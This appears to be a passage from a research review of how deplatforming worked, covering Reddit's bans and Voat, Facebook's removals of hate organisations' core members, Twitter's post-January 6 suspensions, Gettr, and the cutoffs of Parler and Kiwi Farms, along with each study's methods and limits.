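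A third measure, reaction to Reddit's policy, is broader and includes complaints about censorship as well as talk of moving. Its share rose from 0.43% to 1.30% in the QAnon forum and fell from 10.99% to 1.50% in the fat-shaming forum. The QAnon result depends on how the reader's uncertain cases are counted. r/CringeAnarchy's activity on Voat began to rise before the ban, so the ban cannot explain all of the increase.

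Software does even worse than a human reader at identifying posts about moving. Only about 20% of the posts an automatic search flagged were about moving, and the search missed 87% of those that were.

Counting posts that mention moving from Reddit misses people who joined Voat without announcing it, and can include long-standing Voat users writing about the "Reddit refugees". Monti and colleagues estimated 12,049 arrivals from r/GreatAwakening in six months, while only about 155 posts in the first three months mentioned moving. Matching usernames identifies individuals more directly, but it misses anyone who picked a new name and can confuse two people who chose the same one. Monti and colleagues argue that the re-created links between users confirm their matches. This holds for the QAnon followers, but links between r/fatpeoplehate's members were no more common than chance, so they don't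 confirm those matches. Neither method can detect people who went to a site other than Voat.

### What happened to Voat's ordinary forums

Voat also had forums about jokes, games and technology, and most of their users had not joined Voat for the banned communities. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* compares six of these forums with the Reddit forums of the same name from 2014 to 2020. Average toxicity in the Voat forums roughly doubled, from 0.12 in late 2015 to over 0.24 by mid-2018, and then levelled off. Over the whole period, Voat's funny forum averaged 0.229 and Reddit's 0.127. The technology forums were almost equal, at 0.136 and 0.133, perhaps because their users kept to the subject.

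The researchers divide these years into two phases. In the "hostile takeover", from 2015 to 2018, newcomers kept to themselves, as described above. In the "toxic equilibrium", from 2018 to 2020, newcomers and established users mixed, but by then many of the established users had arrived after earlier bans, and toxic talk was normal.

Newcomers changed the forums without becoming prominent in them. In a typical month, only 2% to 6% of newcomers were connected to more people than 90% of established users were. The figure would have been about 10% if the two groups had been equally well connected. The researchers conclude that a receiving site would do better to limit how fast new accounts can join and post than to remove prominent offenders. Removing leaders, which Facebook tried with hate organisations, would have missed most of this change.

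It is less certain that Reddit's bans caused the doubling. The study labels anyone who first appeared after the latest ban as a newcomer, wherever they came from. The number of active users peaked in July 2015, but toxicity was still low late that year and climbed over the next three years. The sudden breaks the researchers found in each forum's toxicity did not coincide with particular bans. The number of active established users also fell, from about 800 in 2015 to 200 by 2020. If the less toxic ones left first, average toxicity would have risen even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The researchers call their results descriptive.

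The two-phase pattern does not hold completely either. Newcomers and established users separated again after the June 2020 ban, although they should have stayed together in the second phase.

The bans harmed Voat, but Reddit's six forums had 158 times as much activity as Voat's, which means far fewer people saw the toxic posts than would have seen them on Reddit. Still, a ban that helps a large platform can ruin a small one, and Voat's original users had no say in Reddit's decision.

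Voat closed on 25 December 2020 because Chastain, who had been paying the bills since March, had run out of money. No company forced it offline at that point, as happened to some other sites. Some of its QAnon followers then moved again, to a site called Poal.

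## Facebook's removal of the core members of hate organisations

Facebook removed the core members of some hate organisations and left their followers in place, unlike Reddit, which closed forums without removing their members' accounts. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, measured what the organisations' followers then saw and wrote on Facebook. Their field data cover the weeks around the start of the George Floyd protests in 2020, before generative AI was widespread.

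### Removing the core at once

Facebook calls the method strategic network disruption. Investigators collect evidence on who belongs to a banned organisation until they have a list of its identifiable core members. Facebook then removes everyone on the list at the same time. In the cases Thomas and Wahedi studied, each disruption removed several hundred people.

They expect removing the core members together to work for two reasons. First, if Facebook removed them one by one, those still there could welcome back anyone who returned under a new name and tell followers about the new account. When all of them are removed together, nobody is left to do that. Returning members also have to drop the language that gave them away, so their friends have trouble recognising them. Second, a committed supporter may search for the organisation on another site, but somebody who merely came across its posts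 probably won't, and an organisation recruits from people like that.

In 2020, Facebook disrupted a violent anti-government network in the United States that called itself "boogaloo". ITPro's *Facebook bans “violent” boogaloo network* reports that Facebook removed 220 Facebook accounts, 95 Instagram accounts, 28 pages and 106 groups belonging to the network. The company also removed another 400 groups and 100 pages that hosted similar content.

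### Six disruptions on different dates

Thomas and Wahedi examined six disruptions of four organisations. They counted a person in an organisation's audience if, in the month before the disruption, they had viewed more than four different posts by the removed members or had interacted with them directly. The study followed a random 10% of each audience daily, 26,359 people in all, which implies a total audience of about 264,000.

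Because the disruptions happened on different dates, the researchers used a staggered version of difference-in-differences. Suppose Facebook disrupts organisation A on day 10 and organisation B on day 30. Until day 30, B's audience shows roughly how A's audience would have behaved without the disruption. The main dataset runs for 44 days and ends before the sixth disruption, so the sixth audience serves as a control throughout. The choice of control matters because hateful content spiked when the protests began, and followers of another hate organisation probably reacted to the news more like A's followers than ordinary users did. The six audiences' viewing of hateful content had also moved in parallel before the first disruption.

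The comparison would be invalid if Facebook had acted whenever an audience became unusually active. Thomas and Wahedi say that the removal dates depended on when investigators had enough evidence, not on what the members or their audience were doing.

After the sixth disruption, no undisrupted audience was left for comparison, so the researchers added six control groups of other Facebook users. These groups extended the data to 73 days. The researchers chose people whose similarity to the audience was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 is the closest possible match. The similarity scores came from a model that places users close together if they interact with similar content. The upper limit was meant to exclude people who were viewing the same posts.

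### The closest followers and everyone else

After a disruption, followers viewed almost 0.5 fewer hateful items per day, a fall of about a tenth from the average of 4.9. Across all six audiences, this would amount to more than 100,000 fewer hateful views a day. Followers also wrote slightly less hateful content, but they wrote less overall, so the hateful share of what they wrote did not change.

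The averages combine people who reacted in opposite ways. Thomas and Wahedi sorted followers by how many of the removed members' posts they had viewed in the two weeks before the first disruption. The most engaged group was the top quarter, who were also more likely to be Facebook friends with the removed members. The least engaged group had viewed none of the posts.

| Outcome | All followers | Least engaged | Most engaged, at first | Most engaged, later |
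|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content viewed | Fell | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Hateful content written | Fell slightly | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Interaction within the audience | Fell | Fell | Rose | Fell |

The researchers tracked the same people before and after the removals, so the rise among the most engaged followers is a backlash in the strict sense. Hate also made up a larger share of what these followers viewed and wrote. They interacted more with one another, but their contact with people outside the audience grew even faster.

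The backlash is less certain than the average fall. It appears in every statistical model the researchers tried except one that adjusts only for the date. Its disappearance within two months is also uncertain for some audiences. The sixth disruption came after day 44, so there are at most 29 days of data on that audience. Adding a sixth disruption to the longer dataset could by itself have changed the average, so the researchers also estimated the effect for each organisation separately. For nearly every organisation and outcome, the increase shrank or turned into a decrease.

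Thomas and Wahedi are optimistic because the people who benefited most were those the organisation had not yet won over, while the angriest followers were probably already under its influence. This argument is good if the main harm is recruitment, but weaker if it is violence by people who are already committed, for whom a few weeks of anger might matter a great deal. The study has no data on offline behaviour.

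### Return, substitution and outside channels

The removals could have failed in three ways, and the researchers looked for signs of each in the followers' behaviour.

After the removals, followers saw less hate and interacted less with one another, which suggests that the core members did not quickly return under new names. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not count returning accounts, and it covers only 73 days. Banned groups can return over a longer period. Bove (2022), in *A Proud Boys network was trying to stealthily mobilize on Facebook*, reports that Meta removed nearly 500 new accounts linked to the Proud Boys, a violent far-right group in the United States, four years after first banning it.

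Followers could also have replaced the organisation with other sources of hate on Facebook. To test this, the researchers excluded everything the removed members had posted and found that followers still viewed less hate. They conclude that the organisations had been pushing hate at their audience, and that most followers were not looking for it. Some of this drop may be automatic, since other people's comments under a removed member's post disappear with the post. But over the longer period studied, even the most engaged followers did not become more hateful towards people outside the audience, which is also evidence against such replacement.

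The test for outside channels is the least convincing. Thomas and Wahedi argue that if the organisation had still reached its followers elsewhere, those followers would have kept writing hateful posts on Facebook, but they wrote fewer. They add that the closest followers would have become less active on Facebook immediately if they had had an alternative. But people can use two sites at once, as many of Reddit's QAnon followers did with Voat. The later fall in activity among the closest followers would also be expected if they had gradually moved to Telegram. The data come only from Facebook, so they cannot show whether a follower lost interest or found the organisation elsewhere.

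### What limits the result

The study covers 26,359 people but only six disruptions. Anything else that affected one organisation's audience that month, such as an arrest or a quarrel between its leaders, could be mistaken for an effect of the disruption. The main results held up under statistical methods designed for small numbers of events, but all six disruptions were by one company during an unusual summer.

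The researchers counted content as hateful if it scored above a threshold on Facebook's own hate speech classifier. A second measure, based on slurs, ideological phrases and the names of organisations, gave similar results. Both measures would miss hate expressed in new code words, and the removals are supposed to make returning members change their language. Some of the measured fall in hateful content might therefore reflect a change in vocabulary.

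Both authors worked for Meta, which had an interest in showing that its removals work, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the company does not share data on individuals. The study's main strength is that Meta's data show what people viewed, which outside researchers can rarely see.

The study compares disrupted audiences with audiences that Facebook had not yet disrupted. It shows that removing the core is better than leaving it in place for the time being, but it does not test whether removing several hundred people at once is better than banning them one at a time. Thomas and Wahedi leave that comparison to future work and say that simultaneous removal might better prevent regrouping but provoke more backlash.

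The researchers expect the findings to apply best to sites where users form communities by interacting, and less to sites that rely on individual recommendations. The findings are therefore a poor guide to the AI-made jihadist videos on TikTok, which also have no core members to remove. AI personas would also weaken the argument for removing everyone at once. Returning members struggle to find one another because they are separate people, but an operator who runs fifty personas already knows where they all are.

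### The same idea on Twitter

Twitter removed 133 accounts linked to the Proud Boys on 10 August 2018. To find out whether the accounts' followers would drift apart, Zhong and Zhang (2025), in *Subdued but Unbroken*, used a list of the followers from the previous month. They analysed more than 12 million tweets by 9,728 of them, from a year before the removal to a year after. Social identity theory holds that people take part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to, and that a threat from outside can draw a group closer together.

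The removal had little effect on how cohesive the followers were and may have led them to interact more with people outside the group, as the closest followers did in the Facebook study.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Everybody in the Twitter sample had chosen to follow a Proud Boys account, so they probably resemble Facebook's most engaged followers more than people who had seen five posts. Zhong and Zhang also measured cohesion, which can stay high while hate speech falls. One of their measures counts 716 hashtags associated with the group, but these include "maga" and "fakenews", which Trump supporters used whether or not the Proud Boys were on Twitter. They had no control group and instead compared the followers' behaviour with a forecast from the year before, so an event such as the congressional elections that November could have hidden an effect. Their sample also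 leaves out accounts that Twitter later suspended, which were probably among the most extreme.

### Meta's disruptions in 2025 and 2026

Meta still uses strategic network disruptions, and those described in its August 2026 chapter on dangerous organisations all concern terrorist groups. In the largest, Meta removed about 8,900 accounts, pages and other items linked to an organisation active in Syria, Iraq and elsewhere in 2025 and early 2026. More than half of these removals came after the two-week effort of February 2025, so either the organisation kept coming back or the early rounds missed much of it. Meta also removed about 1,600 items belonging to a group on the Afghanistan-Pakistan border, and more than 1,000 belonging to an organisation in Colombia and an ally.

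Since 2020, Meta has added automated systems that search for returning accounts between disruptions. One looks for links to propaganda that members post in the comments under popular posts. It has found more than 100 such links in over 10,000 comments and shares, and Meta reports that it made no mistakes.

Meta also messages young people who had followed or interacted with the removed accounts, explaining why they are receiving the message and linking to educational material. It sent these messages to about 130,000 users in Pakistan, 20,000 in Colombia and 8,000 mostly in Germany. Addressing this audience makes sense given the 2023 results, because loosely connected followers seem the easiest to detach. However, the figures only count recipients, and a warning from the platform might further annoy the closest followers.

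Some members of the organisation in Syria and Iraq complained that their work was becoming harder, and a few wanted to leave Meta's platforms before losing their accounts. Meta presents this as a sign of success, but other platforms would then have to deal with the members who left. In its own summary, Meta is more cautious than the 2023 study, writing that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

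### Identitarian accounts and what remained

Most of the recent evidence on the far right comes from activists and campaign groups. The Identitarian movement wants to preserve what it sees as Europe's ethnic identity by sending migrants back. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Targets Major Far-Right Group In France*, Facebook removed the movement's French branch, Generation Identity, in 2018, a couple of weeks after about 100 members put up a plastic fence across an Alpine pass to stop migrants.

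In May 2025 the prominent activists Martin Sellner and Dries Van Langenhove reported that Meta had removed many more Identitarian accounts. Sellner said that nearly all of the movement's Instagram pages were gone. Brussels Signal's *Meta shuts out identitarians and nationalists across Europe* (2025) notes that Meta issued no statement, so the reported scale of the removal depends on the activists' claims, and they had reason to exaggerate it. It is also unclear whether the removal was a strategic network disruption.

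Plenty of accounts existed afterwards. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), a campaign group, reported that white supremacist accounts were spreading on three large platforms, then checked which were still there a month later. Straight Arrow's *Which social media platforms act as ‘superspreaders’ of hate speech?* gives the counts:

| Platform | Identitarian accounts reported | No longer accessible |
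|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 201 | 13 (6%) |
| TikTok | 82 | 21 (26%) |
| YouTube | 29 | 3 (10%) |

These counts do not show how many of the 201 Instagram accounts had survived the removals of May 2025, had returned or were new. In August GPAHE (2026) reported that Meta had removed more Identitarian accounts, but that major platforms still hosted networks promoting the movement's ideas. By its count the movement's online following had grown by 70%, or more than 3 million followers, in three years, though people who follow several accounts were probably counted more than once. GPAHE blames weaker moderation. Meta had relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025, dropping a ban on expressions of contempt and calls for exclusion.

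Even a lasting ban on a leader may achieve little if accounts that spread the leader's content remain. Meta bans the official accounts of Nick Fuentes, an American white supremacist whose followers call themselves Groypers. In January 2026, 105 Groyper accounts on Instagram shared Fuentes's content and had over 1.4 million followers between them, according to Anti-Defamation League (ADL) research reported by The Forward. The ADL found that some Groypers switch their accounts off when they notice Instagram removing posts and return later, so an account that is no longer accessible may only be switched off temporarily.

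The ADL also tested what happens when ordinary users report such material. According to Jewish Insider (2026), the ADL reported 150 accounts and 103 posts between January and February, and Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts. The ADL says Instagram replied in 20 cases that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The test covered only individual reports, so it provides little evidence of what Meta's investigators could do if they treated the same accounts as one network.

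Meta has moved away from treating some movements as networks. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it would remove QAnon and Antifa content only when it also contains signs of a threat. This policy acts on individual pieces of content and leaves the links between accounts in place.

Stricter enforcement might also remove people who do not belong to the organisation, a harm the 2023 study did not measure. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI systems delete Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that the appeal often goes to another AI system. Meta puts its errors at less than 0.1% of all content that users produce, but this does not show what share of its removals were wrong. A platform that removed 0.18% of all posts, half of them wrongly, could truthfully report the same figure.

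Outside review of account removals has only just begun. In December 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case of an Instagram account that Meta had disabled. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a profile picture showing Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and an account name containing a racial slur. Membership of a network is harder for outsiders to review than a picture or a name, because Meta holds most of the evidence.

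## Bans of individual accounts: influencers and Twitter after 6 January 2021

A platform can ban a single account on evidence of what its owner has done, without mapping a network. Platforms have banned many well-known people this way, and in January 2021 Twitter (now X) removed about 70,000 accounts within days of the attack on the US Capitol. The studies of these bans use field data from 2016 to 2022, before generative AI was widespread.

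### Public attention to banned influencers

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, identified 165 bans of 101 public figures, from politicians to podcast hosts, between 2016 and 2021. (Horta Ribeiro also led the Parler study.) They searched Reddit for headlines about people losing their accounts and confirmed each ban in news reports. The bans were on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, and 116 were for hate, harassment or incitement. The list leans towards the English-speaking world because Reddit does.

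The researchers measured how often people searched Google for each influencer and opened the influencer's Wikipedia page. These figures include attention from people who never post and don't depend on which site the banned person moves to. As a control group, they used influencers whom platforms banned later, much as Thomas and Wahedi used audiences that Facebook had not yet disrupted.

Attention to the influencers jumped in the month of the ban and then fell. After a year, it was 63% lower on Google than it would have been without the ban (margin of error 46% to 75%) and 43% lower on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). The method gives every influencer equal weight, so these figures describe a typical influencer, not the combined attention to all 101.

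Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger, since they expect a scandal only to add to later attention, and platforms often ban people during one. But a scandal can also end a career. Zhong and Zhang note that Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right commentator, lost a book deal and campus events as well as his accounts. The ban may therefore not explain all of his decline. The control group may also exaggerate the effect, since some of its members were probably becoming more notorious before their own bans.

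The effect was larger for the third of influencers who were most prominent a year before the ban. Their Wikipedia pages had averaged about 13,000 views a day, compared with 100 for the rest. On Google, the share of attention they kept after a ban was about 59% smaller than the share the others kept. If a ban left a less prominent influencer with 60 of every 100 searches, a prominent one would keep about 25. Bans for misinformation also reduced attention more than other bans did, but only 23 bans were for misinformation.

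The researchers found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and they suggest that platforms consider temporary ones. The evidence for this is thin, because attention on Google after a temporary ban could plausibly have been anywhere from 46% lower to 135% higher than after a permanent one. In the journal version, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and Cluet-i-Martinell (2025) add that bans from several platforms reduce attention more than a ban from one.

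Searches are a poor measure of committed followers' attention, because these followers can subscribe to an influencer's Telegram channel and never search for the influencer again. The researchers suspect that bans mainly reduce attention from people who come across an influencer by chance. That would fit the Facebook results, in which the least engaged followers benefited most, and could also explain why Parler users, who had chosen to be there, moved to other fringe sites when it closed.

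The result may not apply to people or AI personas without a well-known name. On TikTok, where recommendations can bring viewers to an unknown account, a replacement account might regain the banned account's views without anyone searching for it.

### Twitter's removals and accounts that stayed

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) used 49 million tweets to study what happened after Twitter banned three influencers. Conversations about all three became less common, and their supporters became less active and less toxic overall.

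The removals of January 2021 were a much larger test of the same idea. McCabe and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) studied them using a panel of US Twitter users who had posted at least one link during the 2020 election cycle. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, 1,361 of the 599,686 people in the panel, or about one in 440, lost their accounts.

Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that the share of posts with links to misinformation dropped sharply after the removals. Some of the drop came from the banned accounts. Their followers also reshared less misinformation, and other users who had regularly spread false claims, including QAnon followers, left Twitter voluntarily.

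How much a ban achieves depends largely on spillover, its effect on people the platform did not act against. Suppose an account posts 10 false links a day and 30 followers reshare each one, for a total of 310 shares a day. If Twitter bans the account, all 310 disappear if the followers find no replacement, but only the original 10 disappear if they reshare just as many false links from somebody else. A study that counted only the banned account's posts would find a drop of 10 in both cases.

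Spillover also makes the effect harder to measure. Nearly everybody on Twitter had some contact with the banned accounts or their followers, so no group of users on the platform can serve as an unaffected comparison.

McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the effect, because the bans coincided with the riot and the news coverage of it. They found that the sharing of misinformation fell as soon as the 2016 election was over, but stayed fairly high after the 2020 election until 6 January. This makes an ordinary post-election decline a less likely explanation for the later drop. However, many of the false claims were about stopping Joe Biden from taking office, so interest in them might have faded anyway once he was inaugurated on 20 January.

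The study covers only Twitter and ends in February 2021. Horta Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix that the study was methodologically strong but incomplete, because users might have shared more misinformation on other platforms to make up for the drop on Twitter.

### What happened among neighbouring accounts

A longer study found the opposite kind of spillover. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected over 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. They sorted the accounts that discussed vaccines into 25 groups according to who retweeted whom. (They call these groups communities, but nobody joins them, and Twitter did not create them.)

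Three of the groups were on the American right, and one of these included Donald Trump's account. The table compares each group with a forecast based on earlier data. It covers March 2021 to November 2022, a period in which Twitter also suspended accounts that repeatedly broke its rules on medical misinformation.

| Right-wing group | Odds that a vaccine tweet came from the group, relative to forecast | Retweets per follower, relative to forecast |
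|---|---|---|
| Leaders, including Trump | 0.36 times | up 16% |
| Influencers | 3.58 times | up 12% |
| Commentators | 2.74 times | up 88% |

The removals appeared to work on the leaders, but influencers and commentators accounted for a much larger share of the vaccine discussion than forecast. All three groups also linked to lower-quality news sites than before. Broniatowski and colleagues blame Twitter's design, which lets anyone retweet anyone, so material that loses one route can easily spread through nearby accounts. They expect bans to work better on Reddit, where forums are more separate, and less well on newer sites that resemble Twitter, such as Bluesky.

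The study doesn't show that the removals caused the increase, and the researchers describe their results as associations. Vaccines became far more political in 2021, when governments and employers began to require them, and a forecast based on earlier tweets could not have accounted for this. The researchers consider it implausible that some other event hid the policy's success, because the event would have had to affect only vaccine sceptics and last nearly two years. A lasting dispute over compulsory vaccination seems to meet both conditions. Part of the rise also follows from the fall in the leaders' share, because the groups' shares must add up to 100%.

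The study and the one in *Nature* can both be right, because misinformation in general may have dropped in the weeks after the removals while neighbouring accounts took up a new subject over the next two years. Broniatowski and colleagues did not separate real users from bots, so their data cannot show how much of the activity was automated.

Twitter's ordinary users seem to have reacted briefly and then calmed down. Buntain and Snegovaya had surveyed Twitter users around the 2020 election and asked for their usernames. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025), they scored the daily political slant of the news that 793 of these users shared. They compared these users with Reddit accounts that had shared similar news in 2020, since Reddit users had lived through the same events without the same bans.

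After the removals, the Twitter users' news became more partisan, by about the difference between *The Washington Post* and HuffPost. The change wore off within a few weeks, and the long-term trend was towards the centre. People with the strongest views also posted more at first and less later. The matched Reddit accounts moved towards the centre at once, and their longer-term trend did not change. The pattern on Twitter resembles the temporary backlash among the closest followers of hate organisations on Facebook, although few of the people surveyed are likely to have been extremists.

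Buntain and Snegovaya found little sign of migration. The number of users sharing links to Gab, BitChute or Parler rose from 16 before the removals to 23 afterwards. But people can join another site without posting links to it, as many Reddit users did with Voat. The study also covered only users still active in 2022. Conservatives were less likely to be among them, and some of those who reacted most strongly may have left.

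### Who stayed on Gettr

Gettr, a social network much like Twitter, opened in July 2021 and attracted several prominent people whom Twitter had banned. For *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) collected 15 million Gettr posts and 12 million tweets from between Gettr's opening and May 2022. The data therefore include people banned at various times, not only in January 2021.

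They compared 454 verified Gettr users whose Twitter accounts were suspended with 1,588 verified users who were still on Twitter. Both groups had similar interests, posted similar material and shared an audience, so the comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of losing access to Twitter.

| Users | Accounts | Active on an average day | Median toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
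| Banned from Twitter, on Gettr | 454 | 53% | 0.05 |
| Still on Twitter, on Gettr | 1,588 | 10% | 0.04 |
| The same 1,588 people, on Twitter | 1,588 | 69% | 0.09 |
| Unverified Gettr users | about 779,000 | 4% | 0.17 |

The banned users were about five times as active on Gettr as those who could still use Twitter, and they stayed longer. In January 2022 many people joined Gettr after Twitter banned the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and the podcaster Joe Rogan opened an account there. Rogan left within ten days and criticised Gettr's policies. Many new users left too, as did some who had joined months earlier, but the banned users who had joined in July did not leave faster than before.

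Gettr therefore mostly kept people who had no better alternative. Bans gave it a committed group of writers but not a comparable audience. Even at its final size, 4% of unverified users is only about 31,000 people a day, not counting those who read without posting.

The banned users did not become noticeably more toxic over time on Gettr. Earlier research had found that people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more toxic on Gab, and Mekacher and colleagues suggest that the destination may matter more than the ban. People who used both Twitter and Gettr were more toxic on Twitter, especially when they quoted political opponents, who were rare on Gettr. A low toxicity score does not mean a post is harmless, since a polite post can still claim that an election was stolen.

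They also found that Portuguese-language activity on Gettr rose in the weeks before supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's defeated president, stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Steve Bannon's podcast, which Twitter had banned, spread false claims about the election on Gettr. This illustrates what moderators on a large platform may miss once people have moved, but it doesn't show that Gettr contributed to the riot.

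The figures exclude banned users who went elsewhere, changed their username or gave up social media, so they don't measure what share of all banned people moved. The banned users' tweets were no longer available, so it is impossible to tell whether their behaviour had changed. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, the company restored about a third of the banned accounts in the study.

### How the Proud Boys' followers held together

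Zhong and Zhang also studied followers who kept their own accounts, after Twitter removed the Proud Boys in 2018. Twitter chose which accounts to remove based on their links to one group, so the removal targeted a cluster and was closer to Facebook's disruptions than to an influencer ban.

They divided cohesion into three parts: working for the group's cause, interacting with other members and feeling that one belongs. To measure the first, they tracked hashtags, links to right-wing news sites and hateful language. The hashtags' share of tweets fell slightly, while the other two did not change significantly. Interaction changed the most. Followers retweeted one another much less than forecast and retweeted outsiders more. The largest topics in their retweets of outsiders were Trump, patriotism and criticism of the media, together a little over a quarter of the total. A sense of belonging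 was harder to observe, so they counted slogans and other expressions of identity, whose share did not change significantly.

Zhong and Zhang take this to support the theory that outside threats strengthen a group, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The followers kept their political views and vocabulary but had less to do with one another, which a platform would want if it aimed to disrupt an organisation. Their retweets also connected them to a wider conservative audience, which may be a drawback. Events after the ban could also explain some of the change, since police arrested several members after a fight in October 2018 and the founder, Gavin McInnes, resigned as leader in November.

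### When separate bans act on a network

Banning 70,000 accounts at once can be more effective than banning them one by one over years, because fewer accounts remain to tell followers where the others have gone. Facebook removed core members together for the same reason, but its investigators first had to establish who belonged to the network.

Twitter's removals in January 2021 probably worked partly in this way. Miller and Hendrix write that the removed accounts included those of prominent conservative activists and influential QAnon followers. Many of these people presumably followed and retweeted one another. Twitter could break these connections without mapping them, but without a map it could easily leave closely connected accounts in place, and those accounts could carry on the conversation, as the vaccine study suggests.

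This blurs the distinction between individual-targeted and cluster-targeted action, and the available figures cannot show which works better. Searches for an influencer fell by 63%, while the hateful content that followers of Facebook's hate organisations saw fell by about a tenth, but these figures measure different things. If one influencer supplied a tenth of the hateful content that a person saw, seeing 63% less of that influencer's content would reduce the person's total exposure by only about 6%. The periods also differ, at a year for the influencers and at most 73 days on Facebook.

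A direct comparison would require one platform to randomly assign similar groups to two treatments, removing the leading accounts of some groups on a single day and those of others one at a time over several months. Researchers would then measure what followers see there and, as far as possible, elsewhere. Outsiders cannot run this experiment, and even observational studies of Twitter have become harder because the company has closed the data service that academic researchers used.

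## Cutting off whole sites: Parler and Kiwi Farms

People banned from a large platform can move to a smaller site that rarely bans anyone. Its owner is unlikely to close it, so campaigners turn to the companies that keep it online. Several such companies stopped serving Parler in January 2021 and Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, in late 2022. Researchers studied both cases using field data on human users, nearly all of it from before generative AI was widespread.

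### The companies a website needs

*Bad Gateway* (Squire, 2023), a report for the ADL, lists three kinds of company that a website needs: a domain registrar, a web host and a security firm. The Parler and Kiwi Farms cases also involved app stores and backbone networks.

| Company | What it provides | What happens if it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | The site's address | Visitors cannot find the site until it has a new address |
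| Web host | The computers that store the content | The site disappears until its owner moves the content |
| Security firm | Protection from attack | Attackers can knock the site offline |
| App store | A place to download the app | New users cannot easily install it on their phones |
| Backbone network | Long-distance routes across the internet | Part of the internet cannot reach the site |

The usual attack is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a site with fake traffic until real visitors cannot get through. Cloudflare, an American company whose services more than 20% of the web uses, filters out such traffic. It never stored Kiwi Farms' content, so when it stopped serving the forum, it exposed the site to attacks but could not delete any posts.

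### Parler's users went elsewhere

Parler's managers wanted to remove as little content as possible. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple gave the company 24 hours to present a plan for moderating posts, then removed the app, as Gurman (2021) reported in *Apple boots conservative social site Parler from App Store*. Google had already dropped it. Amazon then decided to stop hosting the site, as Gurman and Day (2021) reported in *Apple, Amazon remove Parler over accusations the platform helped incite Capitol attacks*. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and returned with another host on 25 February.

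Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied what Parler's users did in those six weeks, using data from the Nielsen panels of desktop and mobile users from August 2020 to June 2021. Use of other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, rose so much that a larger share of the panel visited fringe sites during the shutdown than before it. But the riot was in the news, and many of the extra visitors may never have used Parler.

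The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences. The treated group had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020. The control group had spent more than three minutes on other fringe sites and less than three on Parler. Matching left 344 people in the treated group and 652 in the control group. The table shows how the shutdown changed a Parler user's chance of visiting each kind of site on a given day.

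| Sites visited | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 | +15.9 |
| All fringe sites, including Parler | No significant change | No significant change |

(The first two rows don't add up to the third because one person can visit both kinds of site on the same day.)

On a typical day, about 16 more of every 100 Parler users on mobile visited another fringe site than would otherwise have done so (margin of error 10 to 22). The study included only 344 Parler users, so it could have missed a modest fall in the total, but it found no sign of a large one.

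Visits are a crude measure of activity because the list of fringe sites includes Telegram, so someone who opened it to message a relative counts as active. The study also does not compare what people saw on Parler with what they saw on the sites that replaced it. Twitter removed many accounts in the same days, and if Parler's users followed those accounts more than the control group did, Twitter's bans may have caused some of the movement to other sites.

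Tracking existing users also misses people who would have joined Parler had it stayed open. The share of the mobile panel using Parler on a given day had risen from at most 0.25% in October to 3.5% after the riot, so the shutdown came during a surge. It is unknown whether the shutdown kept those potential users away from fringe sites permanently. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe sites at once, or acting before a crisis.

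### Kiwi Farms, step by step

Kiwi Farms' members had spent about a decade collecting and publishing personal information about people they mocked, many of them transgender or disabled. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She then started a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) uses the forum's 10.1 million posts, its Telegram channels, web traffic estimates and the campaign's tweets to reconstruct what followed.

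| Date (2022) | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | The Twitter campaign begins | A DDoS attack the next day cuts posting by about 35%, and it recovers a day later |
| 3 September | Cloudflare stops protecting the forum | Posting falls by about 20%, but the forum stays up at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian security firm, withdraws too | The Russian address goes down |
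| 15 September | DiamWall, a third security firm, withdraws | All addresses are down by 18 September |
| 27 September | The forum returns | Visitors gradually come back to the main address |
| 23 October | Zayo, a backbone network, blocks it | The forum is silent for a week |
| 30 October | The forum returns again | It stays up, with about half its earlier activity |

Cloudflare's decision initially drew attention to the forum. Google searches for it rose sevenfold, and visits to its addresses doubled on 4 September. During the outages, many members talked on Telegram instead. In parts of early October and November, posts on the forum and Telegram together exceeded the forum's earlier total, although chat messages are usually shorter than forum posts. Members returned once the forum was back. They did not shift significantly to its main rival, Lolcow Farm, where posting hardly changed. A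 general loss of interest in such forums therefore probably does not explain the fall in activity on Kiwi Farms.

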